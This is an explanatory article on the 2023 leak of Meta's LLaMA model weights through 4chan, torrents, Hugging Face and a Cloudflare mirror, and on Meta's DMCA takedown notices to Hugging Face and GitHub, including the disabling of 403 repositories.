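# The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights and the attempts to take them down

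## What LLaMA was and how Meta restricted access to it

LLaMA, short for "Large Language Model Meta AI", is a family of four language models that Meta, the owner of Facebook, released on 24 February 2023. A language model continues a piece of text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Meta made the code for running LLaMA public but gave the trained models only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, copies appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and Meta began sending copyright takedown notices to websites that hosted them. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called the leak the first public one of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. The leak raised the question, which has come up again since, of what a takedown can still achieve once many people have copies of a model.

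### Weights, and why the file is the model

A model's weights, also called parameters in most contexts, are the numbers it learns in training. They start out random, so the model initially produces noise. During training, a program feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights to make the right token slightly more likely. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper Meta published with the models, reports training the two smaller models on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. Training the largest model took about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 processors, or roughly a million processor-hours.

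When training ends, the developer saves the final weights in a file. To use the model, a computer loads that file, converts text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in layer after layer (80 in the largest LLaMA), and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The code for this is short, and other engineers can rewrite it. The weights are expensive to produce but can be copied like any other file. Someone who downloads them gets the result of those million processor-hours without paying for any of them.

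Most of Meta's competitors avoided this exposure by keeping their model weights private. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI offered their newest models only through consumer products or an API, which lets other software send requests to a company's servers. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that this let OpenAI control how GPT-3 and ChatGPT were applied and filter violent or sexual content. A company that offers a model this way can also keep logs, close an account or replace the model overnight.

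None of this is available to a developer whose model runs on someone else's machine. Whoever holds the model can also change how it behaves by training it on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of models with downloadable weights, notes that developers cannot recall such models after release, and that users can get past built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model or by writing prompts that defeat them ("jailbreaking").

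LLaMA had few safeguards to bypass. Meta's *LLaMA Model Card*, a data sheet for prospective users, described it as a base model that had not been trained on human feedback and could therefore produce toxic or offensive content and incorrect information. Meta advised against building applications on it without further work on the risks. To control how people used LLaMA, Meta therefore relied on choosing who received the file and on what terms.

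### The models and their reported results

The four models have 6.7, 13.0, 32.5 and 65.2 billion parameters. Meta rounded these to 7B, 13B, 33B and 65B. Its download script labels the third model "30B", however, and both names are in use.

Touvron and colleagues deliberately kept the models small. They observed that, over a model's lifetime, the cost of running it matters more than the cost of training it, and that a smaller model trained for longer can end up cheaper for the same quality. They compared the models mainly with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. The table shows some of their results, in per cent.

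| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-3 (175B) | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Everyday common sense | 78.9 | 79.2 | 84.2 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 81.0 | 80.1 | 82.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 51.4 | 52.7 | 56.0 |
| RACE-high | Reading comprehension | 45.5 | 47.2 | 51.6 |
| MMLU | Knowledge across 57 subjects | 43.9 | 46.9 | 63.4 |
| TruthfulQA | Share of truthful answers | 28 | 47 | 57 |

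Most of the 13B model's leads over GPT-3 were narrow, and it trailed on PIQA. The result was striking because a model with less than a tenth of GPT-3's parameters could perform comparably while running on a single graphics processor. The 65B model was competitive with the best models that Google and its sister company DeepMind had described, but on MMLU it scored below both DeepMind's Chinchilla (67.5) and Google's PaLM (69.3). Touvron and colleagues suggested this was because they had trained on too few books and academic papers. They also raised the 65B model's MMLU score from 63.4 to 68.9 by briefly fine-tuning it on instructions, and anyone else with the weights could attempt the same sort of improvement.

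These abilities are now of historical interest. LLaMA-65B solved 10.6% of the problems in MATH, a collection of middle-school and high-school mathematics. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that leading systems had already reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and they have gone well beyond that since.

### The application

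In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), its announcement of 24 February, Meta said it was "publicly releasing" the model as part of its commitment to open science. Meta argued that few researchers could afford to train or run large models, which kept them from understanding how the models work and slowed efforts to fix bias, toxicity and false statements. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a post quoted in BigDATAwire's *Meta Releases LLaMA Foundation Language Models to Researchers* (2023) that the company was "committed to this open model of research".

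Meta kept the models closed to the general public in the same announcement, saying it would license LLaMA for non-commercial research and decide on access case by case "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Applications were open to academic researchers; people affiliated with organisations in government, civil society and academia; and industrial research laboratories anywhere in the world. Meta did not specify in the announcement which kinds of misuse it had in mind. After the leak, a spokesperson defended the policy in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* as a way to "balance responsibility and openness", and told Vice that Meta had shared its earlier language models in a similar way.

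Applicants filled out a Google form linked from Meta's code repository on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. If Meta approved a request, it emailed the applicant a personal download link. According to the setup instructions in that repository, *LLaMA*, the applicant then pasted the link into a short script supplied by Meta, which had a blank for the "presigned url from email", and ran it. The script substituted each file's name into the link and downloaded the files one at a time from Meta's servers, for whichever of the four model sizes the applicant had listed.

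A presigned link of this kind carries its authorisation in the address. The server checks that the signature is valid, but not who is using the link. Meta issued the link to one applicant, but anyone who obtained it could use it until it expired or Meta disabled it. Disabling it would only stop further downloads from Meta's servers, since files already on a researcher's disk could be used without any contact with Meta.

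Meta received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA, according to *Meta and Microsoft Introduce the Next Generation of Llama* (Meta, 2023), its July announcement of the successor model, Llama 2. The company did not say how many it approved. Even a modest approval rate would have put complete copies on thousands of machines, and the policy depended on every recipient keeping the files private.

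### Two licences

Meta released the code and the weights on different terms. The download script, for example, carries a notice placing it under version 3 of the GNU General Public License, a standard open-source licence. Anyone may use, change and redistribute such code, including for profit, but must keep the same terms when redistributing it.

Meta licensed the weights under its own contract, the *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which gave researchers a free, worldwide right "to reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works of the Software", solely for non-commercial research. It also prohibited military work, surveillance and biometric processing. These limits on use extended to anything a licensee built from LLaMA and to any data the model produced, which would include text generated to train a different model. Researchers could not transfer or sublicense their rights without Meta's written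 consent. Any breach ended the licence automatically, and Meta could also revoke it at any time by giving notice.

Some of the drafting is odd. A licensee could "distribute" LLaMA, and had to attach the licence and a copyright notice to any copies, but could not license the recipients. This seems to leave unclear who could properly receive a copy from a researcher. A colleague with their own approval presumably could, but Meta did not specify this. The word "weights" does not appear in the agreement either. Meta defined the licensed "Software" as any "computer program, algorithm, source code, object code, or software" that it made available under the licence, which describes the code better than a file of learned numbers. Meta also granted all the rights in the licence "under Meta's copyright interests", which presupposes that it had a copyright in what it was releasing.

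### File size and quantisation

How far a set of weights can travel depends partly on how large it is, and the size is easy to work out. Each parameter takes up a fixed number of bits, and there are eight bits in a byte, so:

file size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Meta distributed LLaMA at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. The four models have 117.4 billion parameters in total, which gives 234.8 billion bytes, or about 235 gigabytes (GB). The developer Shawn Presser, who posts on GitHub as shawwn, downloaded the full set in March 2023 and counted 235,164,838,073 bytes, very close to the calculated size. All four models fit on an inexpensive portable drive.

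Running a model is more demanding than storing it, because the weights have to fit in a computer's working memory. Quantisation eases the problem by storing each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values and a 4-bit number only 16, so quantising means rounding every weight to the nearest value on a much coarser scale. The file shrinks in proportion:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits |
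|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.7 | 13.4 GB | 3.4 GB |
| 13B | 13.0 | 26.0 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 33B | 32.5 | 65.0 GB | 16.3 GB |
| 65B | 65.2 | 130.4 GB | 32.6 GB |
| All four | 117.4 | 234.8 GB | 58.7 GB |

When each weight is stored in 16 bits, the largest model needs several data-centre processors. At 4 bits per weight, it can run on a well-equipped desktop computer, and the smallest model fits in an ordinary laptop's memory.

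Actual files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts because quantisation programs also store a scaling factor with each small block of weights. The *quantize* documentation page for llama.cpp, a program for running such models on ordinary computers, lists the 65B model at 120 GB before quantisation and 38.5 GB after, a reduction of about two thirds rather than the predicted three quarters.

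The rounding made the models only slightly worse. An older table on the same page lists perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a sample of text. Going from 16 bits to 4 raised it from 5.91 to 6.16 for the 7B model and from 5.25 to 5.39 for the 13B model. The 13B model at 4 bits predicted text better than the 7B model at 16 bits, from a file about half the size, so a larger model with coarser weights was the better choice for someone with limited hardware.

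### Torrents and magnet links

A torrent lets people download files from one another instead of from a single server. The person who creates it divides the files into small pieces and records a fingerprint of each piece, a short code computed from its contents. Downloaders share the pieces they already have while they collect the rest. Their software uses the fingerprints to reject anything damaged or altered, so a completed copy is identical to the original. The files remain available as long as the people still connected hold all the pieces between them, even if the first uploader has left. An ordinary download fails if the owner of the server removes the file.

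Participants need a way to find each other. A server called a tracker can keep a list of them, but current BitTorrent software can also work without one, using a directory that the participants' computers maintain together.

A magnet link is a line of text containing a torrent's fingerprint, which identifies files by their contents rather than by a fixed location. When a user pastes the link into a BitTorrent program, the program searches the network for computers that hold the matching files and starts downloading from them. Anyone who has the files can make such a link, and it is short enough to fit in a forum post or web comment. The one that circulated for LLaMA was about 125 characters long.

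## How the weights got out and spread

The leak began with a download that Meta had authorised. Someone packaged the files as a torrent and posted it on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Within three days, users had also uploaded copies to Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models, and Shawn Presser had put the full set on a fast public server.

### From an approved download to 4chan

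On 1 March 2023, a visitor to Meta's GitHub repository asked whether Meta had approved anyone yet. Early the next day, other visitors reported that they had their links but were having trouble with the download script. The leak followed within hours. A user named "llamanon" posted a torrent of LLaMA on 4chan's technology board, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*. The post appeared in a large thread called AI Chatbot General, where users tested how well new chatbots could role-play.

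Applicants who followed Meta's instructions ended up with a copy of the download script that had a working personal link saved in it. Whoever made the torrent left one of these copies in the folder with the weights.

Nobody has shown that llamanon was the approved applicant. The applicant could have passed the folder, including the script, to a friend or colleague who then made the torrent. The script does suggest that the weights leaked through the approval process rather than, for example, a break-in at Meta.

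### The date and contents of the first torrent

News outlets disagree about the day of the post. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop both date it to Friday 3 March, but Analytics India Magazine puts it at about 9:45 p.m. in India on Thursday 2 March (16:15 UTC). That was late morning on Thursday in New York, so American time zones do not explain the difference.

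The earlier date is almost certainly correct. A GitHub user filed a pull request (a proposed change to someone else's repository) asking Meta to add the torrent to its own instructions. GitHub recorded the request at 23:05 UTC on Thursday 2 March, so the torrent must have existed by then. Wikipedia's article on LLaMA, as it stood in May 2023, also dated the upload and the pull request to 2 March. The Friday date may reflect when the link spread beyond 4chan and journalists noticed it.

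Accounts of the contents differ too. Analytics India Magazine reported that llamanon had released only the 7B and 65B models. Those two would come to about 144 GB, but *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro* (Willison, 2023) described the torrent in the pull request as a 240 GB download with all four sizes. llamanon's *LLaMA INT8 Inference guide*, first published on 4 March, gave a magnet link, asked readers to share "all the model weights" and discussed the memory that the 13B and 30B models needed. Presser later checked a complete set of four models against the same magnet link.

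Adding the two middle models later would have changed the magnet link, so the torrent that circulated under llamanon's name must have held all four models. The first post may have offered a smaller torrent, which llamanon replaced within a day or so. That would explain the magazine's account, but no other source describes such a torrent.

### The pull requests and the Hugging Face copies

A user named ChristopherKing42 titled the pull request "Save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". Analytics India Magazine read it as a dig at Meta's application process. Amjad Masad, chief executive of the programming company Replit, was the first to notice it, according to 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked*, and described it as an attempt to replace Meta's Google form with the torrent. 80 Level assumed that the leaker had filed the request, but there is no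 particular reason to think so, since the link had already been on 4chan for almost seven hours.

The joke also advertised the leak. A pull request becomes public as soon as someone files it, even if the repository's owner never accepts it, so people who came to Meta's page to learn about LLaMA could now find the torrent there. Meta had still not responded to the request on 25 March, according to Wikipedia. It may simply have neglected the request, since its new repository had received more than 100 questions and pull requests by 4 March. A commenter on the technology forum Slashdot asked whether the whole affair was a publicity stunt, given that the link had stayed up for days. This seems unlikely, because Meta was sending takedown notices to other websites from 6 March.

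At first the torrent was slow because few people had complete copies to share. On 3 March a visitor to Meta's repository posted the magnet link and asked for help after finding no one "seeding" (sharing the full set of files). The next morning another visitor reported that the download had not started after 30 minutes.

Later on 4 March, the user Jainam213 filed a second pull request, this time linking to copies on Hugging Face and saying the torrent was slow. Hugging Face delivered files from its own servers, so downloads did not depend on other users staying connected. This also meant Hugging Face could remove the copies, which it did after Meta complained.

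People also began to change the files as they passed them on. By 5 March, llamanon's guide pointed readers to weights that another anonymous user had converted, and to a patch that let Hugging Face's software load LLaMA. Converting a file to another format can preserve the learned numbers but change how they are stored. The converted file then has a different fingerprint, so a search for exact copies of Meta's files would miss it.

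### The link inside the torrent

Presser was one of the people downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours, he told The Verge in an interview whose transcript he published (Presser, 2023). He looked through the files that had already arrived and found the script with the personal download link still in it. The link worked, and LLaMA began downloading directly from Meta's server at up to 220 megabytes per second.

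He announced the discovery on Twitter and created a GitHub repository, llama-dl, with a script that anyone could run by pasting one command into a terminal. He pointed the command at a fixed version of the script, so that someone who broke into his account could not swap in a malicious one.

To show that the torrent was genuine, Presser downloaded all four models with the script and then opened the magnet link in WebTorrent, a BitTorrent program, from the same folder. The program checked the downloaded files against the torrent's fingerprints and immediately began sharing them with others. Since those files had come from Meta's own server, this was good evidence that the torrent contained Meta's weights. The Verge reported that Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, separately reached the same conclusion by comparing the leaked version with the official one.

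The link stopped working within two hours of the announcement. Presser (2023), in *llama-dl*, noted at 2:43 a.m. US Central time on 5 March that Facebook had "closed off this download vector". Meta has not explained the shutdown. Someone there probably saw the announcement or noticed the traffic. A presigned link can also expire at a preset time, but it would be quite a coincidence for that to happen so soon after Presser publicised it.

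About 64 hours had passed since llamanon's post. If the script was in the torrent from the start, Meta either had not looked inside the torrent or had not acted on what it found. Meta could disable the link without anyone else's cooperation, and doing so took effect at once. By then, Presser already had all the files on his machine.

### The mirror on Cloudflare R2

Presser was at first inclined to do nothing more. He told The Verge that he was with friends when the link died at about 2 a.m., and then realised he could host the files himself.

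The usual obstacle was cost, because cloud storage companies typically charge the person storing a file an "egress fee" for every gigabyte that leaves their servers. At an assumed price of 5 cents per gigabyte, one download of the full LLaMA set would cost the host about $12, and a thousand downloads almost $12,000. Presser had run into this problem before while distributing a version of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, for a chess project.

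Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offered a storage service called R2 that had no egress fees, which are charges for transferring data out. Customers paid only for how much they stored and for how long, so a mirror would cost roughly the same to keep online whether ten people used it or ten thousand. A private individual could therefore afford large-scale distribution. Presser had seen someone else use R2 to distribute a model and decided to try it.

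He told The Verge that he finished in 90 minutes. His updates on llama-dl are 75 minutes apart, at 2:43 and 3:58 a.m., but he wrote in the first that he was already copying the files, so the two accounts are compatible. He then changed the script to download from R2 instead of Meta.

Unlike the torrent, the mirror relied on a single customer's Cloudflare account, which the company could close. But the mirror also strengthened the torrent, because its files were identical and anyone who had downloaded them quickly from R2 could open the magnet link and start sharing them. Presser had done this in his test, and he asked readers to do the same.

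### How long each route took

The full set was 235,164,838,073 bytes. Dividing that by the transfer rate in bytes per second gives the download time. At 11 MB/s, for example:

235,164,838,073 ÷ 11,000,000 ≈ 21,379 seconds, or 5.9 hours

The table compares the routes, using Presser's figures.

| Route | Rate | Time for all four models | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torrent, as described to The Verge | About 4 MB/s or less | More than 16 hours | Time from Presser, rate calculated |
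| Torrent, as described on llama-dl | About 11 MB/s | 5.9 hours | Rate from Presser, time calculated |
| R2 mirror | 40 MB/s | 98 minutes | Measured |
| Meta's server, whole download | 202 MB/s | 19 minutes | Measured |
| Meta's server, at peak rate | 220 MB/s | 18 minutes | Calculated |

The two torrent figures differ by almost a factor of three. Both could be right, since a torrent's speed depends on how many people are sharing it and on their connections, which change from hour to hour. The lower figure on llama-dl dates from 4 March. Presser did not say exactly when his software had predicted 16 hours.

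His figures for Meta's server are not entirely consistent either. The timed download took 19 minutes and 21 seconds, or 202 MB/s, but on the same page he gave the average as 120 MB/s. At that rate the download would have taken 33 minutes, close to the "~30 minutes" he mentioned to The Verge, so he may have been describing a different run.

These discrepancies don't change the practical result. Closing the link removed the fastest way to get the weights, but once the mirror was up, someone with a connection like Presser's could still download everything in under two hours. Without the mirror, the torrent would have taken most of a day at worst. Anyone who wanted only the 7B model needed less than 6% of the data.

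### How far the copies spread

No one knows how many people downloaded the weights. Presser's announcement had more than 140,000 views by the time of the interview on 6 March, and he assumed that thousands of people had used the script, but he had no count. A count of script users would also have missed people who took the files from the torrent or Hugging Face.

Having the files also did not guarantee good results. Presser recalled that in the first days the consensus on Twitter was that LLaMA was poor. He blamed the default settings in Meta's sample code, which he thought made the model choose its words too randomly and did nothing to stop it repeating itself. After he changed them, he thought LLaMA came close to the GPT-3 model OpenAI was selling access to, and he published the new settings on 7 March.

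Running LLaMA took less hardware than Meta's original file sizes suggested. On the morning of 5 March, Presser quoted a user who was running the 65B model on one rented Nvidia A100 processor for $1.50 an hour. The user had quantised the weights to 8 bits, shrinking them to about 65 GB so that they fit in the processor's 80 GB of memory. llamanon's guide explained a similar method for people with home computers. Together, the guide and the one-line script removed much of the specialist work an amateur would have needed to do to get a working copy.

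### Whether Meta could identify the leaker

Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left a unique identifier "in the leaked model" and had put their personal details at risk. According to Presser's more precise account, the identifying information was the personal link in the script, which Meta would have generated for one applicant. He said he would be "shocked" if Meta did not have a list of the links it had sent out, which it could search for a match. He did not believe the leaker was a Meta employee.

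A match would give Meta the details the applicant had entered on the form, but these might be false and would not prove that the applicant had made the torrent or written the 4chan post. If Meta kept server logs, it could also check which internet addresses had used the link before Presser made it public, after which anyone could have used it.

The weights themselves probably would not have helped trace the leak to a particular applicant. Di Ferrante found that the leaked and official versions matched, which suggests that Meta had not hidden a different mark in each recipient's copy. This is not conclusive, because The Verge did not describe how he compared them. If the copies had no such marks, the leaker could have made the files untraceable by deleting one small script before making the torrent.

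There is no public sign that Meta identified the leaker or took action against them. Analytics India Magazine reported on 6 March that the torrent was still available and that Meta did not appear to have done anything. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about the leak's origin, and it has not announced a lawsuit or named an applicant. It may have investigated privately. Under the licence, the breach would have automatically ended the applicant's rights, so Meta would not have needed to announce the termination.

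Presser used his own name throughout. He acknowledged on llama-dl that it might be illegal to knowingly use a private link meant for someone else, but he doubted that Meta would pursue people for it. He thought doing so would damage the company's reputation among researchers, because it had advertised LLaMA as open source.

Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit AI lab EleutherAI, was more concerned about the effect on those researchers. She told The Verge that disregarding "good faith attempts to disseminate technology" would make relations with the public more adversarial and future releases harder.

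### What Meta told the press

Meta neither confirmed nor denied the leak. It told Vice that it shared its models with researchers so they could help evaluate and improve them, and that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". Joelle Pineau, the managing director of Meta AI, used the same words in a statement quoted by The Verge. Those attempts had already succeeded, and anyone with a BitTorrent program had been able to download the weights since 2 March.

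*Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023), published in Fortune on 8 March, reported that Meta would continue its open research practices. By then, Meta had begun asking websites to take down copies of the weights.

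## Meta's takedown notices and what the platforms did

Meta asked Hugging Face to remove a copy of LLaMA in the week of 6 March 2023. Two weeks later, a contractor acting for Meta complained to GitHub about llama-dl, Presser's download script, and GitHub disabled 403 repositories in response. Both complaints alleged copyright infringement, so they fell under section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that gives copyright owners a way to get material removed from a website without going to court.

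### The procedure under section 512

Users of any website that accepts uploads from the public may upload other people's work. According to GitHub's *Guide to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, a single infringement claim can carry damages of up to $150,000. Congress therefore offered websites a "safe harbour". A service that stores files for its users owes no damages for their infringements if it removes material promptly when the copyright owner complains and meets some other conditions, such as having a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts.

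Under section 512 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, a valid takedown notice needs six things:

- the signature of someone authorised to act for the owner
- the name or description of the copyrighted work
- the material to be removed, with enough information for the host to find it
- the sender's contact details
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that neither the owner nor the law permits the use
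- a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender has authority to act for the owner.

The sender of a takedown notice does not have to prove that a copyright exists. The owner of a US work must register it before suing for infringement, but can send a notice without registering it, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*.

A host may legally ignore a takedown notice, since the Copyright Office describes compliance as always voluntary. But a host that ignores a valid notice loses the safe harbour for that material and may have to pay damages if the copyright claim succeeds. Removing the material is much safer, because Section 512 protects a host that does so in good faith from claims by the uploader, even if the material was lawful. Hosts therefore tend to remove material first and leave the dispute to the uploader and the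 claimant. GitHub tells its users that it "exercises little discretion" beyond checking that a notice meets the minimum requirements.

After removing the material, the host must promptly tell the uploader, who can reply with a counter-notice. In it, the uploader must give their name, address and telephone number, agree to the jurisdiction of a US federal court, and swear under penalty of perjury to a good-faith belief that the host removed the material through "mistake or misidentification". The host forwards the counter-notice to the claimant. Unless the claimant reports that it has sued the uploader, the host restores the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice.

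The law backs counter-notices, the second half of this procedure, less firmly. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* that nothing compels a service to honour a counter-notice. A host that ignores one loses only its protection against a lawsuit by the uploader, who may have little to sue over.

The oaths are also uneven, because a claimant swears only to its authority to act for the owner, while an uploader swears to a belief about the removal itself. Section 512(f) does make anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing liable for the resulting damages and legal fees. In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2016), a federal appeals court also required claimants to consider fair use, the rule that permits some unauthorised copying, before sending a notice. But it would still be hard to prove that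 a claimant knowingly misrepresented its rights in model weights, because the law on them was unsettled.

The US Supreme Court has since weakened hosts' financial reason to comply with takedown notices. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music*, decided on 25 March 2026, it held that a service is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended that infringement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a claimant must prove that the service encouraged the infringement or was tailored to it, not just that it knew about the infringement and did nothing.

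Goodwin's *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the Supreme Court's ruling covers content platforms as well as internet providers. It also quotes Justice Sonia Sotomayor's view that the majority had made the safe harbour obsolete. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* is more cautious and expects most services to keep following the safe harbour procedure as an extra layer of protection. The ruling came too late for Hugging Face and GitHub to rely on it in March 2023.

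### The request to Hugging Face

Hugging Face stored the weights on its own servers, so this was a standard hosting case, except that it was unclear whether anyone can hold a copyright in weights. Clement Delangue, the company's chief executive, published a staff message about one user's LLaMA repository. The staff wrote that Meta had asked for the removal of "this published model", which Meta called an unauthorised distribution and a copyright infringement or "improper/unauthorized use". They did not endorse Meta's position. Delangue warned users against uploading LLaMA weights, and the repository was already offline when Vice covered the story.

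Vice described both the message and the repository as GitHub's, which was almost certainly a mistake. Delangue ran Hugging Face, the message concerned a published model, and Meta's known complaint to GitHub came two weeks later. Vice did not name the user. The repository may have been one of the copies that Jainam213 had advertised on Meta's GitHub page on 4 March.

The later letter to GitHub also contains the unusual phrases "Meta Properties" and "improper/unauthorized use", which suggests that Meta sent both sites the same form letter. The second phrase is also broader than section 512, which deals only with copyright. If a researcher broke the LLaMA licence by sharing the files, for example, Meta might have had a contract claim, but a breach of contract alone would not have entitled it to a DMCA takedown.

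A Hugging Face user who wanted to contest the removal would have had to give Meta a real name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a US court, which someone who had just uploaded leaked files would have reason to avoid. Meta could also have tried to identify an anonymous uploader without suing. Section 512(h) allows a copyright owner to give a federal court clerk a copy of its notice and request a subpoena ordering the host to disclose what it knows about the user's identity. There is no public sign that any Hugging Face uploader contested a removal or that Meta requested a subpoena.

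### The letter to GitHub

Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) is dated 20 March. OpSec Online, a brand-protection company, sent it on Meta's behalf, and GitHub published a copy the next day with personal details removed. By then, llama-dl had been pointing to Presser's Cloudflare mirror for 15 days. Meta has not explained why it waited so long to act against a widely publicised repository.

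The letter reads like a form designed for pirated films rather than a language model's weights, which people don't stream or exhibit. OpSec complained of content that GitHub was "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading and/or streaming", and wrote that nobody could "exhibit" Meta's property without written permission.

The letter is also vague about what Meta owned. OpSec identified the protected work as "LLaMA (Large Language Model Meta AI)" and linked to Meta's announcement of 24 February, which covered both the public code and the restricted weights. Presser had not copied the announcement. OpSec presumably meant the weights, but the word "weights" does not appear in the letter.

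GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* allows a claimant to identify a published work by linking to its web page. For unpublished work, it suggests describing the work and explaining that it is proprietary. A sentence about the restricted model files would have followed this suggestion and made it easier to notice that llama-dl did not contain them.

OpSec declared that the information in the notice was accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that it had authority to act for "the owner of an exclusive right that is allegedly infringed". This wording closely follows section 512. OpSec swore that it had Meta's permission to send the notice and assumed that Meta owned some exclusive right, but did not swear that LLaMA was copyrightable or that llama-dl infringed it. GitHub's recommended wording is stricter because the claimant also swears that the whole notice is accurate.

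GitHub also asks claimants to state that they have considered fair use, which OpSec did not do. The omission did not make the notice invalid, because Section 512 does not require this statement and OpSec may have considered fair use without mentioning it.

Besides requesting the removal, OpSec asked GitHub to take "appropriate actions" against the account holder. GitHub advises claimants to try to contact the user directly before sending a notice, but doesn't require it. In a more recent dispute, Meta did contact the publisher directly. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that Meta emailed a legal notice to Heretic, an open-source project, in May 2026, and that the project removed its modified Llama models from the repositories it controlled.

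### Why GitHub disabled 403 repositories

GitHub cannot disable individual files, so when a notice covers only part of a repository, it gives the owner about one business day to delete or change the disputed files. When a notice covers the whole repository, GitHub disables it without this waiting period.

GitHub seems to have treated OpSec's letter as a complaint about the whole repository. *Anatomy of a takedown notice* explains that since March 2021 GitHub has added a remark to published notices if it gave owners a chance to make changes before acting on them. The llama-dl notice has no such remark. With a day's warning, Presser could have deleted the script and perhaps kept the rest of the page online.

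The other 402 repositories were forks, which are users' own copies of a GitHub repository that remain linked to the original. GitHub does not normally disable forks along with the original, because their owners may have changed them or may have a separate legal defence. It expects claimants to investigate the forks and list the ones they consider infringing.

GitHub makes an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories, which would be difficult to review in full. It may disable the entire network if the claimant states that it has reviewed a "representative number" of forks and believes that "all or most" infringe to the same extent as the original. OpSec's letter contains GitHub's suggested sentence word for word. The letter switches from "we" to "I" for that sentence, so OpSec must have pasted it in.

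OpSec did not report how many forks it had opened, and was not required to. At least some of them may have been useless for downloading LLaMA, because a fork does not update itself when the original changes. Anyone who forked llama-dl before Presser switched the script to his mirror would have kept a dead link unless they later updated their fork. An early copy of Presser's repository, from before the switch, survives on a server outside GitHub.

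The phrase "all or most" allows for a few such exceptions, but their owners lost access along with everyone else. To get their repositories back, they would have had to file a counter-notice for a script that no longer worked.

The same rule caused a larger mistake in 2026, after Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic named one repository and nearly 100 forks in its notice, but also alleged that all or most of the forks were infringing, so GitHub disabled a network of about 8,100 repositories. Ars Technica reported that many were legitimate forks of Anthropic's own public repository. Anthropic then reduced its claim to one repository and 96 forks, according to PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. The llama-dl network started from Presser's own repository, so GitHub was much less likely to disable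 Meta's official code by accident.

### Hosting the weights and pointing to them

The early copy of llama-dl contains two files, a README page and a short script called llama.sh. Neither file contains LLaMA's weights, but llama-dl offered two ways to find them, the script and the torrent's magnet link.

News coverage has tended to blur this distinction. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that users had hosted the model on both GitHub and Hugging Face. This may be true of other GitHub repositories, but the one Meta named in its notice did not host the model.

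Section 512(c) covers material that a service stores for its users. Section 512(d) protects services that refer people to infringing material through a directory, pointer or hyperlink, and a notice under it must identify the link that the claimant wants removed. OpSec gave the address of the repository as the location of "infringing material or activity". It did not identify any link or say whether it objected to the script, the magnet link or the whole page.

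Meta could have defended this by arguing that the script's only purpose was to copy LLaMA. In Meta's view, people who ran it without a licence were infringing copyright, and subsection (c) covers material that is "the subject of infringing activity" as well as material that infringes directly. The argument is reasonable if copyright protects LLaMA's weights at all.

It is harder to argue that the repository itself copied something Meta owned. GitHub warns claimants that web addresses are generally not copyrightable. The script seems to have started as Meta's download script, since Presser wrote that "this script" had come with the torrent. But Meta had released that script under an open-source licence that permits redistribution.

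The difference between storing and linking could also have affected Presser's chance of getting the repository back. The 10-to-14-day rule applies to material that a host stores for a user and removes under subsection (c). A service that removes a link under subsection (d) does not have to follow that rule to stay protected from the user's claims. GitHub's policy does not draw this distinction, and lets any user whose content was disabled by mistake file a counter-notice.

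Meanwhile, ChristopherKing42's pull request, another pointer to the weights, was still unanswered on Meta's own GitHub page five days after OpSec's letter.

### The counter-notice and the return of llama-dl

Presser published a counter-notice dated 31 March 2023 that looks very much like a prompt to a chatbot and the chatbot's answer. The text begins with an instruction to draft a reply to Meta's notice "on the basis that neural networks trained on public data are not copyrightable", followed by Meta's letter and then a reply. He could not have sent the text as it stood, because the reply still contains placeholders such as "[Your Name]" and "[Phone Number]".

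The draft includes the required oath and consent to a US court's jurisdiction, but lacks the personal details and signature needed to make it effective. We cannot tell from these blanks whether Presser filed it. He could easily have filled them in and sent it privately, or he may have removed his details before publishing the text.

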